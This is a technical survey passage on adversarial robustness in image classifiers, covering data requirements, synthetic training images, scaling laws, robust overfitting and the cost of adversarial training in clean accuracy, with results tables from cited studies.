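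In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide CIFAR-10 network that classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. The network had enough capacity to be robust on the images it had seen, so they asked whether it had seen enough of them.

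### A model in which one example is enough

Schmidt and colleagues studied the question in a setting simple enough for exact proofs. Each example has d input values and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is

x = yθ + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value

The positive class is centred at the vector θ and the negative class at −θ, and the learner does not know θ. The length of θ is about √d, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 1. The noise σ may be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d, which makes any single value a poor predictor of the label.

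For example, let d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ be 3.7. Even a learner who knew θ could guess the label correctly from a single value only 61% of the time. But a learner who sees just one example can use yx as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, the margin averages 3,072, because the small agreements between the two examples add up over all the values. Its standard deviation is only about 800, because most of the noise cancels, so the classifier is almost always right. Schmidt and colleagues proved more generally that, with high probability, a single example gives a clean error of at most 1%.

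As in the earlier worked linear example, an attack lowers the margin by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise from the one training example, which raises the sum to about 9,400, so a budget of 0.33 reduces the average margin to about zero. If the learner knew θ and used it as the weights, the sum would be only 3,072, and the average margin at the same budget would still be about 2,060, or ten standard deviations. A very robust classifier therefore exists, but one example isn't enough to learn it.

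More examples help because averaging over n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. While noise still dominates, the attack succeeds unless n is larger than about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² can be proportional to √d, the number of examples must grow with ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples, up to a constant factor, are enough to keep the robust error at or below 1% for budgets of up to a quarter.

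### The lower bound for every learning method

Perhaps a cleverer method than averaging could manage with fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues showed that it could not save much. They drew θ at random, with each entry from a standard normal distribution, and set σ to a constant times the fourth root of d. If

n ≤ c · ε²√d / log d

for a certain constant c, the expected robust error of any classifier is at least ½(1 − 1/d). This is almost as bad as guessing. The bound holds for any kind of classifier and any amount of computation. The proof has four steps:

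1. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of each entry of θ is still close to zero. Its typical size is √(n / (σ² + n)).
2. The largest of the d estimates is about √(2 log d) times the typical size. If it is no larger than ε, the attack can subtract the whole estimated centre from every positive example and add it to every negative one.
3. Given what the training data reveal, both classes now have the same distribution, centred at zero. A classifier that labels a share p of these inputs positive gets 1 − p of the positive examples and p of the negative ones wrong, which averages to one half.
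4. When n is small compared with σ², the condition in step 2 becomes n ≤ ε²σ² / (2 log d). Substituting for σ² gives the square root of d.

The attack in this proof uses only one change per class and does not depend on the classifier, so the same changes fool any classifier trained on those examples. Similarly, adversarial images made for one real network often fool others.

The theorem describes how the number of examples required grows with the input dimension d, but it doesn't give the number needed for a real dataset. For d = 3,072, the ratio √d / log d is only about 7, and the proof doesn't specify the constant factor. Real images are also distributed very differently from the two spherical Gaussians in the theorem.

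### When a different classifier removes the need

The second model of Schmidt and colleagues shows that the need for more data depends heavily on the type of data and the classifier. Each input value is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is at least a constant divided by the fourth root of d. One training example is again enough for 1% error on clean inputs.

A linear classifier still needs about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust at budgets comparable to τ. At budgets above 3τ, no linear classifier is robust, no matter how many examples it learns from. But rounding each input value to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1. With rounding, the classifier learned from one example has a robust error of at most 1% at any budget below 1.

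Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so thresholding should work there too. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds and found that the network needed far fewer images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholds made no significant difference.

A network can learn this thresholding through adversarial training alone. In the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were active. Each of those three had a single nonzero weight, so it compared individual pixels with a threshold. Good results on MNIST are therefore a poor guide to how much data robust training needs on other images.

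Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. For each subset size, they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes. The networks always needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on clean images. Clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did on SVHN, the only dataset large enough to show this.

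### Synthetic training images

To get more training data for CIFAR-10, researchers train a diffusion model on the existing photographs instead of collecting many more. The model generates new images by removing noise step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack at 8/255, across different amounts of this generated data.

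| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The runs with more images also trained for longer, but longer training alone explains little of the gain. With 1 million images, doubling the training time raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points.

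The diffusion models behind these results learned only from CIFAR-10. The theorem's lower bound covers every procedure that starts from n examples, including one that first trains an image generator on them, so synthetic images can't make up for a shortage of information in the original data. Since these images raised robust accuracy by 12 points or more, the original 50,000 photographs must have contained information that plain adversarial training failed to use. Schmidt and colleagues' suggestion that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly may hold for the usual training method, but the dataset itself did not impose that limit. The synthetic images also reduce robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training.

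### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much robustness improves with more data and larger networks. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Training used nearly every image only once. Seven versions of the image generators produced datasets of different quality. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, ranged from 35.5 to 1.65, where lower is better.

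They then fitted a formula to the test loss, using the TRADES loss with β = 5. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of images, the fitted version is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The third is the loss that remains however large the network or dataset is. Lower-quality images increase this third term and reduce the part of the loss that more images can remove.

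For the best generator and the largest network and dataset, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. For the smallest network and dataset, they are 0.16, 0.22 and 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight-line conversion from loss to accuracy, which gives robust accuracies of about 71% and 56% for these totals. The returns diminish quickly. Ten times as many images would reduce the second term by about 40%, which would raise accuracy by only three or four points at the top of the range.

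The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder, the WRN-70-16 in the table above, was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network (79 million weights instead of 267 million) on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%.

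The study's best network had 366 million weights and trained on 300 million different synthetic images, many of them more than once, mixed with the original photographs. It reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. Another network, trained without any real photographs, reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

### The predicted ceiling

Even with an unlimited network and unlimited images, the floor would remain. It corresponds to about 84% robust accuracy with images from the best generator, and 90% with perfect images (an FID of zero). Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that coming close to 90%, which they also take to be human performance, would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024, and several hundred million times the computation used for their best network.

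These predictions extend far beyond the measurements and depend on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve without a floor on the loss. For images with an FID of 1.76 and 10²⁵ operations, the simpler curve predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88% accuracy by the same conversion, while the formula above predicts 0.61, or about 80%. It is therefore partly an assumption that accuracy has a ceiling, and the ceiling's position is uncertain.

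The human study is independent evidence for a ceiling. AutoAttack had made the best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and then the clean ones. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also classified the attacked versions. Assuming the people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set was 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's accuracy was 85.3%.

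Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable animal or object of another class. The rest were mostly too unclear to classify. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and average human accuracy rises to 96.5%.

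The match between the ceiling and the human average may be partly coincidence. The participants scored about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so they must also have misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions. Roughly a third of their errors therefore had nothing to do with the attack. The images were also made to fool one particular network, and attacks on a more robust network might mislead people more often. The study had three participants, all authors or close colleagues, so it shows that some attacked images no longer fit their labels but gives only a rough idea of how many.

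The weaker attacks used in training may also produce invalid images. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied their ten-step training attack to a test image of a horse, the result could be seen as a horse, a dog or something between the two. If this also happens to training images, the network has to learn from labels that no longer match the images.

### Newer architectures and training signals

More recent work suggests that a different architecture can replace some of the scale. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine, instead of sliding filters over the image. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the transformer ViT-B/2 reached 71.3% robust accuracy with 50 million synthetic images, slightly better than the WRN-70-16, which has about three times as many weights. But with 20 million images and a shorter training run, it reached 66.4%, slightly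 below the much smaller WRN-28-10.

Huang and colleagues also gave the diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of each training image and recorded the activations in its middle layers. They then trained the classifier so that its features for the attacked image could predict these activations. This lengthened CIFAR-10 training by only about 4%. Robust accuracy rose by 2.4 points without synthetic images, but by less than one point for the WRN-28-10 with 1 or 20 million synthetic images. ViT-B/2 with 50 million improved to 72.0%, still below the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

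When Huang and colleagues took the extra signal from a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, instead of from the diffusion model, robust accuracy fell below the level reached with no extra signal. Learning to generate images seems to produce features that a network doesn't get from learning to classify them.

They also doubt that image quality is the main reason synthetic data works, and point out that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. This remains a conjecture. Bartoldson and colleagues found that quality matters over a wide range of FID, but their measurements do not explain why even good synthetic images help as much as they do.

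### Pre-training

Another way to supply data is to start from a network already trained on a larger dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adversarially trained 40 such networks, with 5 to 90 million weights, at 4/255 on six small image datasets. It ranked the results by accuracy on clean images, images under three kinds of AutoAttack, and images with ordinary damage such as blur and snow.

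Convolutional networks performed best on all six datasets. The best overall was ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network pretrained on about 22,000 ImageNet categories with normal training. Large networks also clearly outperformed medium and small ones, even though the final datasets were small. So a large network can be the better choice for a small dataset if it has already learned general features from other data.

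Adversarial pre-training was the best starting point only when the second stage was limited to five epochs or to the last layer. When the second stage trained the whole network for 50 epochs, the best adversarially pre-trained model ranked ninth. Normal pre-training can evidently provide much of what a robust network needs, and the network can learn robustness afterwards.

Synthetic images also improve the robustness of pre-trained networks. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues started from networks pre-trained on unlabeled images. At a budget of 4/255, adversarial training gave ConvNeXt-B a robust accuracy of 49.4%. Adding 4 million synthetic images raised this to 54.3%, and adding the diffusion model's features raised it to 56.4%. The corresponding transformer began higher, at 51.6%, but ended lower, at 55.5%.

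Increasing data and model size without adversarial training gives a different kind of protection. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, most of them trained normally, against visible changes such as geometric masks, blur and changes of artistic style. Ten times as much training data was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and ten times as many weights with a drop of about 13. None of these attacks used the model's gradients or kept within a small perturbation budget, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to PGD.

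## Why do adversarially trained networks overfit?

More data and larger networks raise robust accuracy, but training longer on the same images can lower it. Partway through adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images is still rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this effect "robust overfitting" in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and found it on every dataset they tried.

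### The decline in robust test accuracy

Rice and colleagues trained networks against ten-step PGD, mostly for 200 epochs, and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. For ImageNet, they continued training a published robust network. The table compares each network's best result with its average over the last five epochs. The perturbation budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

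| Dataset | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best point | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Clean accuracy kept rising slightly while robust accuracy fell, except on ImageNet, where the results fluctuated a lot. In normal training, by contrast, test accuracy usually levels off or keeps improving, even though the network can fit its training images almost perfectly.

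On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, then declined. Smoother schedules did not prevent the decline, and they lowered the peak. Making the network wider raised both the peak and the final accuracy, but the final accuracy was still well below the peak.

The decline had distorted comparisons between training methods. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, using a network saved near its peak, which looked like a large improvement over plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained a network with TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its own peak, reached 57.7% under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used.

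Choosing the peak by looking at test images slightly overstates robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues instead used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop training a ResNet-18, it reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% at the peak chosen on test images.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with a one-step attack can fail much more suddenly. Accuracy under the one-step attack stays high, while accuracy under PGD collapses, sometimes almost to zero. The same three researchers had named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" in earlier work.

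The collapse is possible because a one-step attack finds a harmful image only if the loss keeps rising all the way to where the step lands. The network can lower the loss at that point by becoming robust, or by making the loss rise and then fall again before that point. If the loss is 0.1 at the clean image, 3 halfway to the perturbation limit and 0.1 again at the limit, a one-step attack that jumps to the limit reaches a loss of only 0.1. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak. Once the loss has this shape, training on images from the one-step attack no longer corrects it.

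Rice and colleagues saw the collapse on CIFAR-10 when each attack started from a random point and took a step of 10/255 within a budget of 8/255, but not when the step was 7/255. About 62% of pixel values land exactly on the limit with the longer step, compared with 44% with the shorter one. The shorter step therefore trains the network on more of the space inside the budget, which may be why it prevented the collapse.

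Running PGD on a batch of training images reveals catastrophic overfitting immediately. This test doesn't detect robust overfitting, because the network does resist PGD on its training images. The two can also occur separately. With the 7/255 step, robust accuracy still declined gradually, from 46.3% to 40.2%.

### Memorising hard images

One explanation for the gradual decline is that a few training images are too hard to learn robustly, so the network eventually memorises them. Liu, Huang and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over all epochs (*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, 2021). The easiest images in each class looked alike, while the hardest were more varied and included some that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

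They then trained ResNet-18s on subsets of 10,000 images. Robust test accuracy did not decline when the subset contained the easiest images, but it did decline when the images were chosen at random. Training on the hardest images failed to produce a robust network. When they trained on the full dataset, the loss on easy images fell first, and the loss on the hardest images fell fastest late in training, just as robust test error began to rise.

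Their theorem for linear models shows why the choice of training images matters more under attack. Suppose training on easy images gives an average test margin of 3 and training on hard images gives 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Without an attack, the error rates are 0.1% and 2.3%. An attack that lowers every margin by 1 raises them to 2.3% and 15.9%, so the difference grows from about 2 percentage points to almost 14. But in this linear model, adversarial training produces the same classifier as normal training, so the theorem doesn't explain why adversarial training in particular would lead to memorisation.

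Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then trained on only the easiest or hardest 10,000.

| Training images | Normal training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
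| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

Normally trained networks learned about as much from the hard images as from the easy ones, but what adversarially trained networks learned from the hard images barely carried over to new images. The attack must therefore remove most of what makes the hard images useful.

In another test, Lee and colleagues trained one network with the 5,000 hardest images and one without them. Under attack, the first classified up to 100% of these images correctly, and the second about 0%. This gap is partly due to the researchers selecting images that networks tended to get wrong, so it is weaker evidence of pure memorisation than it appears.

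Removing images from the training set is a better test of whether memorising them does harm. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, although clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. Removing more than about the hardest 20% of images lowered robust accuracy again, so moderately hard images are useful.

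They also offer a theory in which ordinary images have one strong input that survives the attack and many weak inputs that do not. Hard images lack the strong input and instead have an extra input that survives the attack during training but not on new images. Each added hard image moves weight from the strong input to the extra one, which lowers robust accuracy. This theory nearly restates the hypothesis, since it assumes that hard images contain something the network can only memorise.

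Which images are too hard depends on the network. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds, and examined them at their peak robust accuracy. All 60 of the small MobileNet-V2 networks misclassified the same 8,979 training images. For ResNet-18 the number was 5,217, and for WRN-34-10 it was 1,559. Wrong labels therefore can't explain most of the images that small networks misclassify. Liu, Huang and colleagues had found that architecture hardly affects an image's difficulty, but they measured difficulty by ranking images against each other. That ranking could stay much the same while larger networks learn more of the hardest images.

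### Learning the signal, then the noise

A network can be robust on its training images without being robust on new ones. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) constructs such a classifier from an ordinary, non-robust one. The new classifier returns a training image's label for any input within the perturbation budget of that image, and the ordinary classifier's answer for all other inputs. It is perfectly robust on the training set and accurate on clean test images, but adversarial attacks on test images still fool it easily.

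For N training images with D values each, this classifier also needs only about N × D more weights than the ordinary classifier, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, a truly robust classifier needs a number of weights that grows exponentially with D. Real networks have enough capacity for this kind of memorisation. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that they can fit attacked training images even when the labels are random, although some training methods fail to converge.

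To show how training could arrive at such a classifier, Li and Li analysed a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images. Each image is a set of patches. One patch contains a fixed pattern, multiplied by +α or −α according to the class, and the others contain random noise. The attack can change only the pattern patch, but it can remove nearly all of the pattern. The training loss combines clean and attacked images. Learning then has three phases:

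1. The filters align with the pattern, which is at full strength in the clean images.
2. The network now classifies clean images well, so they produce little gradient. The attacked images contain too little of the pattern to teach the network more about it. If 1% of the pattern remains and the network cubes each filter's response, its contribution to the score is a millionth of what it was.
3. The loss on attacked images is still high, and the only other thing that distinguishes them is their noise. The filters grow along the noise until the network has memorised every training image.

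Li and Li proved that clean test error and robust training error both approach zero, while robust test error ends at about one half or more. In a simulation with 20 training images, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set. On new images, it reached 98.5% clean accuracy and 17.5% robust accuracy. But the simulated attack's budget equaled the pattern's strength, α, so the attack could erase the pattern completely, and no classifier could have exceeded 50% on new attacked images. The theorem also describes only the end of training, not the earlier rise in robust accuracy that real networks show.

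With a smaller budget, similar data can lead to the opposite result. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied a simplified transformer on images made of one signal patch and several noise patches. They proved that it can fit the attacked training images almost perfectly and still be robust on new ones. If the signal has length μ and the attack can move each patch by up to τ, the robust test error is at most

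exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/μ)² )

where d is the size of a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. When τ is half of μ, the exponent is a quarter of its value without an attack. When τ is 99% of μ, it is a ten-thousandth, and the guarantee is worth very little. Li and Li assume a budget in this extreme range. Their theory may therefore describe images whose useful signal is barely larger than the budget better than it describes a whole dataset.

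Lee and Chung extend the theory to include images with a robust pattern that the network cannot represent. The network memorises noise when it is trained to give confident answers on these images. They tested the idea with distillation, which trains a student network to match the class probabilities of a teacher network. Using a teacher saved at its peak performance reduced the student's overfitting, but using the same teacher from the end of training made it worse.

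### Instability from a non-smooth loss

A third explanation involves the jumps in the gradient that slow convergence. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) imagined training a network twice, on datasets that differ in a single image. If swapping that image changes the loss on any image by at most a small amount, the average gap between training and test loss is no larger than that amount.

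Take a convex loss, n training images and T updates with step size α. Let L be the largest possible gradient, and let η = 2εL_θx be the jump from the bound of Liu, Salzmann and colleagues. Even when both runs pick the same image, the jump can push their weights apart by αη. They pick the swapped image with probability 1/n, which adds at most 2αL. After T updates, the expected gap in loss is therefore at most

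L · αT · (η + 2L/n)

Normal training has only the second term, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The term with η grows with the budget and the number of updates, and does not shrink with more data. To test this, Xiao, Fan and colleagues trained networks at a constant learning rate with budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy declined faster at larger budgets, which is consistent with the bound.

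*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) infers from a similar bound that robust test error would rise during training even with unlimited data. This does not follow, because the bound is only an upper limit, and a very loose one when n is much larger than T. Training then almost never uses the swapped image, so two runs with the same random choices nearly always produce identical networks. Jumping gradients can cause overfitting only if training reuses images often enough.

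### Where the explanations disagree

All three explanations predict worse overfitting at larger budgets, so varying the budget cannot show which is right. The explanations differ on which images matter. The stability bound is the same for any set of images, and in Li and Li's theory the network memorises every training image. If hard images are the cause, removing them should stop the overfitting.

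In a fairly clean comparison by Liu, Huang and colleagues, the easy and random subsets had the same number of images, budget and number of epochs, but robust accuracy declined only when the network was trained on the random images. Jumping gradients therefore can't be the whole cause, unless the jumps are much smaller for easy images. The uniform bound can't capture such a difference. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) derives bounds that depend on the data distribution and the initial weights, which could in principle account for it.

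The explanations also imply different effects of adding training data. If memorisation is the cause, the decline should weaken as training reuses each image less. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a normally trained classifier, they no longer saw a severe decline, although robust accuracy fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. This result and the subset experiments favour memorisation, mostly of hard images, as the cause. Li and Li's theory plausibly explains how this memorisation happens if it is extended to include unlearnable images.

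### How much the remedies recover

Early stopping avoids the whole decline in robust accuracy, about 8 points on CIFAR-10, but cannot raise the peak. Rice and colleagues compared it with other remedies on a ResNet-18. Robust accuracy ended at 44.8% with the best weight decay setting, 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels), and 51.2% with cutout (which masks part of each image), compared with 53.1% for early stopping. Only the extra unlabelled images clearly raised the peak, to 59.8%.

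Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights instead of their latest values. Xiao, Fan and colleagues proved that, for a convex loss, averaging over the whole run halves their bound on the gap. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues developed a related method that also pulls the weights towards their running average during training. It removed the late decline on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

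| Training loss | Ordinary updates | With averaging method | Ordinary updates, extra data | Averaging method, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial loss | 50.8% | 51.7% | 58.4% | 59.1% |
| TRADES | 51.9% | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.8% |

The method helped about as much with extra data as without it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that overfitting and lack of data are separate problems. But averaging also smooths out random fluctuations in the weights, which would improve accuracy even in a network that was not overfitting.

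Other methods reduce the pressure to fit hard images. Lee and colleagues applied more label smoothing to harder images, which trains the network toward less than 100% confidence in the correct class. They tested a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with adaptive auto attack, a strong attack that adjusts its starting points.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.2% | 51.8% |
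| Distillation and weight averaging | 88.3% | 53.5% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 86.2% | 54.0% |
| Smoothing by difficulty and weight averaging | 87.1% | 55.9% |

In a separate comparison, smoothing every image equally gave only 52.0%, so giving hard images more smoothing matters. However, some of the method's apparent gains depend on the attack. On SVHN, the method raised robust accuracy from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD, but only from 35.2% to 42.0% under adaptive auto attack.

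Fast training methods can gain more. Liu, Huang and colleagues started from a method that reuses each image's previous attack and adds one step per epoch. With a 34-layer WideResNet, this method reached 44.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Giving hard images less weight raised accuracy to 46.2%. Replacing part of each label with a running average of the network's own predictions raised it to 51.2% in 38 epochs.

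## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost?

The remedies for overfitting mainly recover robust accuracy. Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy by an average of about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and about 14 on CIFAR-100, compared with normal training of the same network. The size of the drop depends heavily on the training data, the network and the perturbation budget.

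### Choosing a baseline

Measuring how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy requires a normally trained baseline with the same architecture. RobustBench lists a clean accuracy of 93.7% for the best robust network of Bartoldson and colleagues, a WRN-94-16. That is about 6 points below the best normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier, which reaches 99.5%, but that classifier may owe its lead to a better design or to pre-training on far more images. The gap is only 1 or 2 points when the baseline is a normally trained WRN-28-10, a much smaller network from the same family, which reaches 95% or 96%.

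The most direct comparisons come from training the same network both normally and adversarially. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 percentage points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one. Few later papers include the normally trained network. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* filled this gap by comparing the clean accuracy of each of 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with five normally trained references: the best model, the best model up to the year the robust model came out, the median of the top ten, the median of all models, and a model with the same architecture. The table gives the average drop in clean accuracy in percentage points.

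| Dataset and budget | Models | Best | Best by that year | Top-ten median | Median | Same architecture | Same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

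The last column leaves out the 94 models, about half, whose architecture matches are approximate. VanillaBench found no published normal accuracy for their exact architectures, so it used that of a related one.

For CIFAR-100, the exact matches are much more reliable, even though there are only ten. VanillaBench lists its most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WRN-70-16, with a clean accuracy of 75.1% and a loss of 20.2 points, which implies that normal training would reach 95.3%. The substitute network, a WRN-40-8, reaches that accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a normally trained WRN-28-10 reaches only about 81% on CIFAR-100. VanillaBench seems to have subtracted from the CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. The same mistake probably affects the other WRN-70-16 models and inflates the average loss of 17.5 points.

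VanillaBench also reports two models that beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points, but neither case compares a robust network with a normally trained one of the same architecture. The ImageNet model is an ordinary ResNet-50 with zero robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues include in their model list for comparison. Leaving it out raises the average loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet from 8.5 to 8.8 points. The CIFAR-10 model is a WRN-70-16 trained on extra data at the l-2 budget, and its baseline is the smaller WRN-40-8.

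Several other features of the comparison blur the averages:

- About a quarter of the CIFAR models at 8/255 used additional data, which would probably have helped a normally trained network too. This makes the cost look smaller than it is.
- Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 have robust accuracies below 2%. These are failed defences that kept about 90% clean accuracy, so they also lower the apparent cost.
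- The baselines come from different training recipes. VanillaBench uses 96.0% for a normal WRN-28-10, but the one on RobustBench reaches 94.8%.
- The newest robust models date from 2024.

A loss of about 8 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore a fair average for the published models, but adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy by that much. For example, the WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images is only 2 to 4 points below normal training.

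### The trade-off within one method

More data and larger networks improve both clean and robust accuracy, so the most robust models also tend to have above-average clean accuracy. VanillaBench's ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models. The trade-off is easier to see when researchers hold the data and network fixed and vary only how much the training emphasises robustness.

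In TRADES, the weight β controls this emphasis. The table compares the ResNet-18 of Zhang and colleagues, trained on the original CIFAR-10 photographs, with a ViT-B/2 transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). The transformer was also trained on 50 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD for the ResNet-18 and under AutoAttack for the transformer, so only the changes within each network are comparable.

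| β | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | ViT-B/2, clean | ViT-B/2, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 93.4% | 71.0% |

As β increased from 0.1 to 1, the ResNet-18 gained about four points of robust accuracy for every point of clean accuracy it lost. Between β = 2 and β = 5, it gained only about 0.7 points for every point lost.

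The transformer gained essentially nothing from a β above 2. At β = 6, its clean accuracy was 93.1% and its robust accuracy 70.7%, both lower than at β = 2. So a badly chosen β can cause part of a robust network's loss in clean accuracy. The best value also differs between networks. Earlier work that Wu and colleagues cite found that WideResNets had their highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at β = 5.

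The perturbation budget has a larger effect. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives results for a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-step method designed to avoid catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack at the training budget.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 85.7% | 62.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 42.4% |
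| 12/255 | 71.1% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | 58.4% | 25.9% |

Each 4/255 increase in the perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy by more than the last, first by 5.9 points, then 8.7, then 12.7. Even at the smallest budget, the network's clean accuracy is about 9 points below that of RobustBench's normally trained WRN-28-10. These losses are larger than those of the best multi-step methods, so the table is a better guide to how the loss grows with the budget than to the smallest achievable loss.

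Clean accuracy shows how much a network has lost to adversarial training only if the network is actually robust. In the same experiments, another one-step method kept 74.6% clean accuracy at 16/255, 16 points more than the method in the table, but its robust accuracy was zero because of catastrophic overfitting.

### Uneven losses across classes

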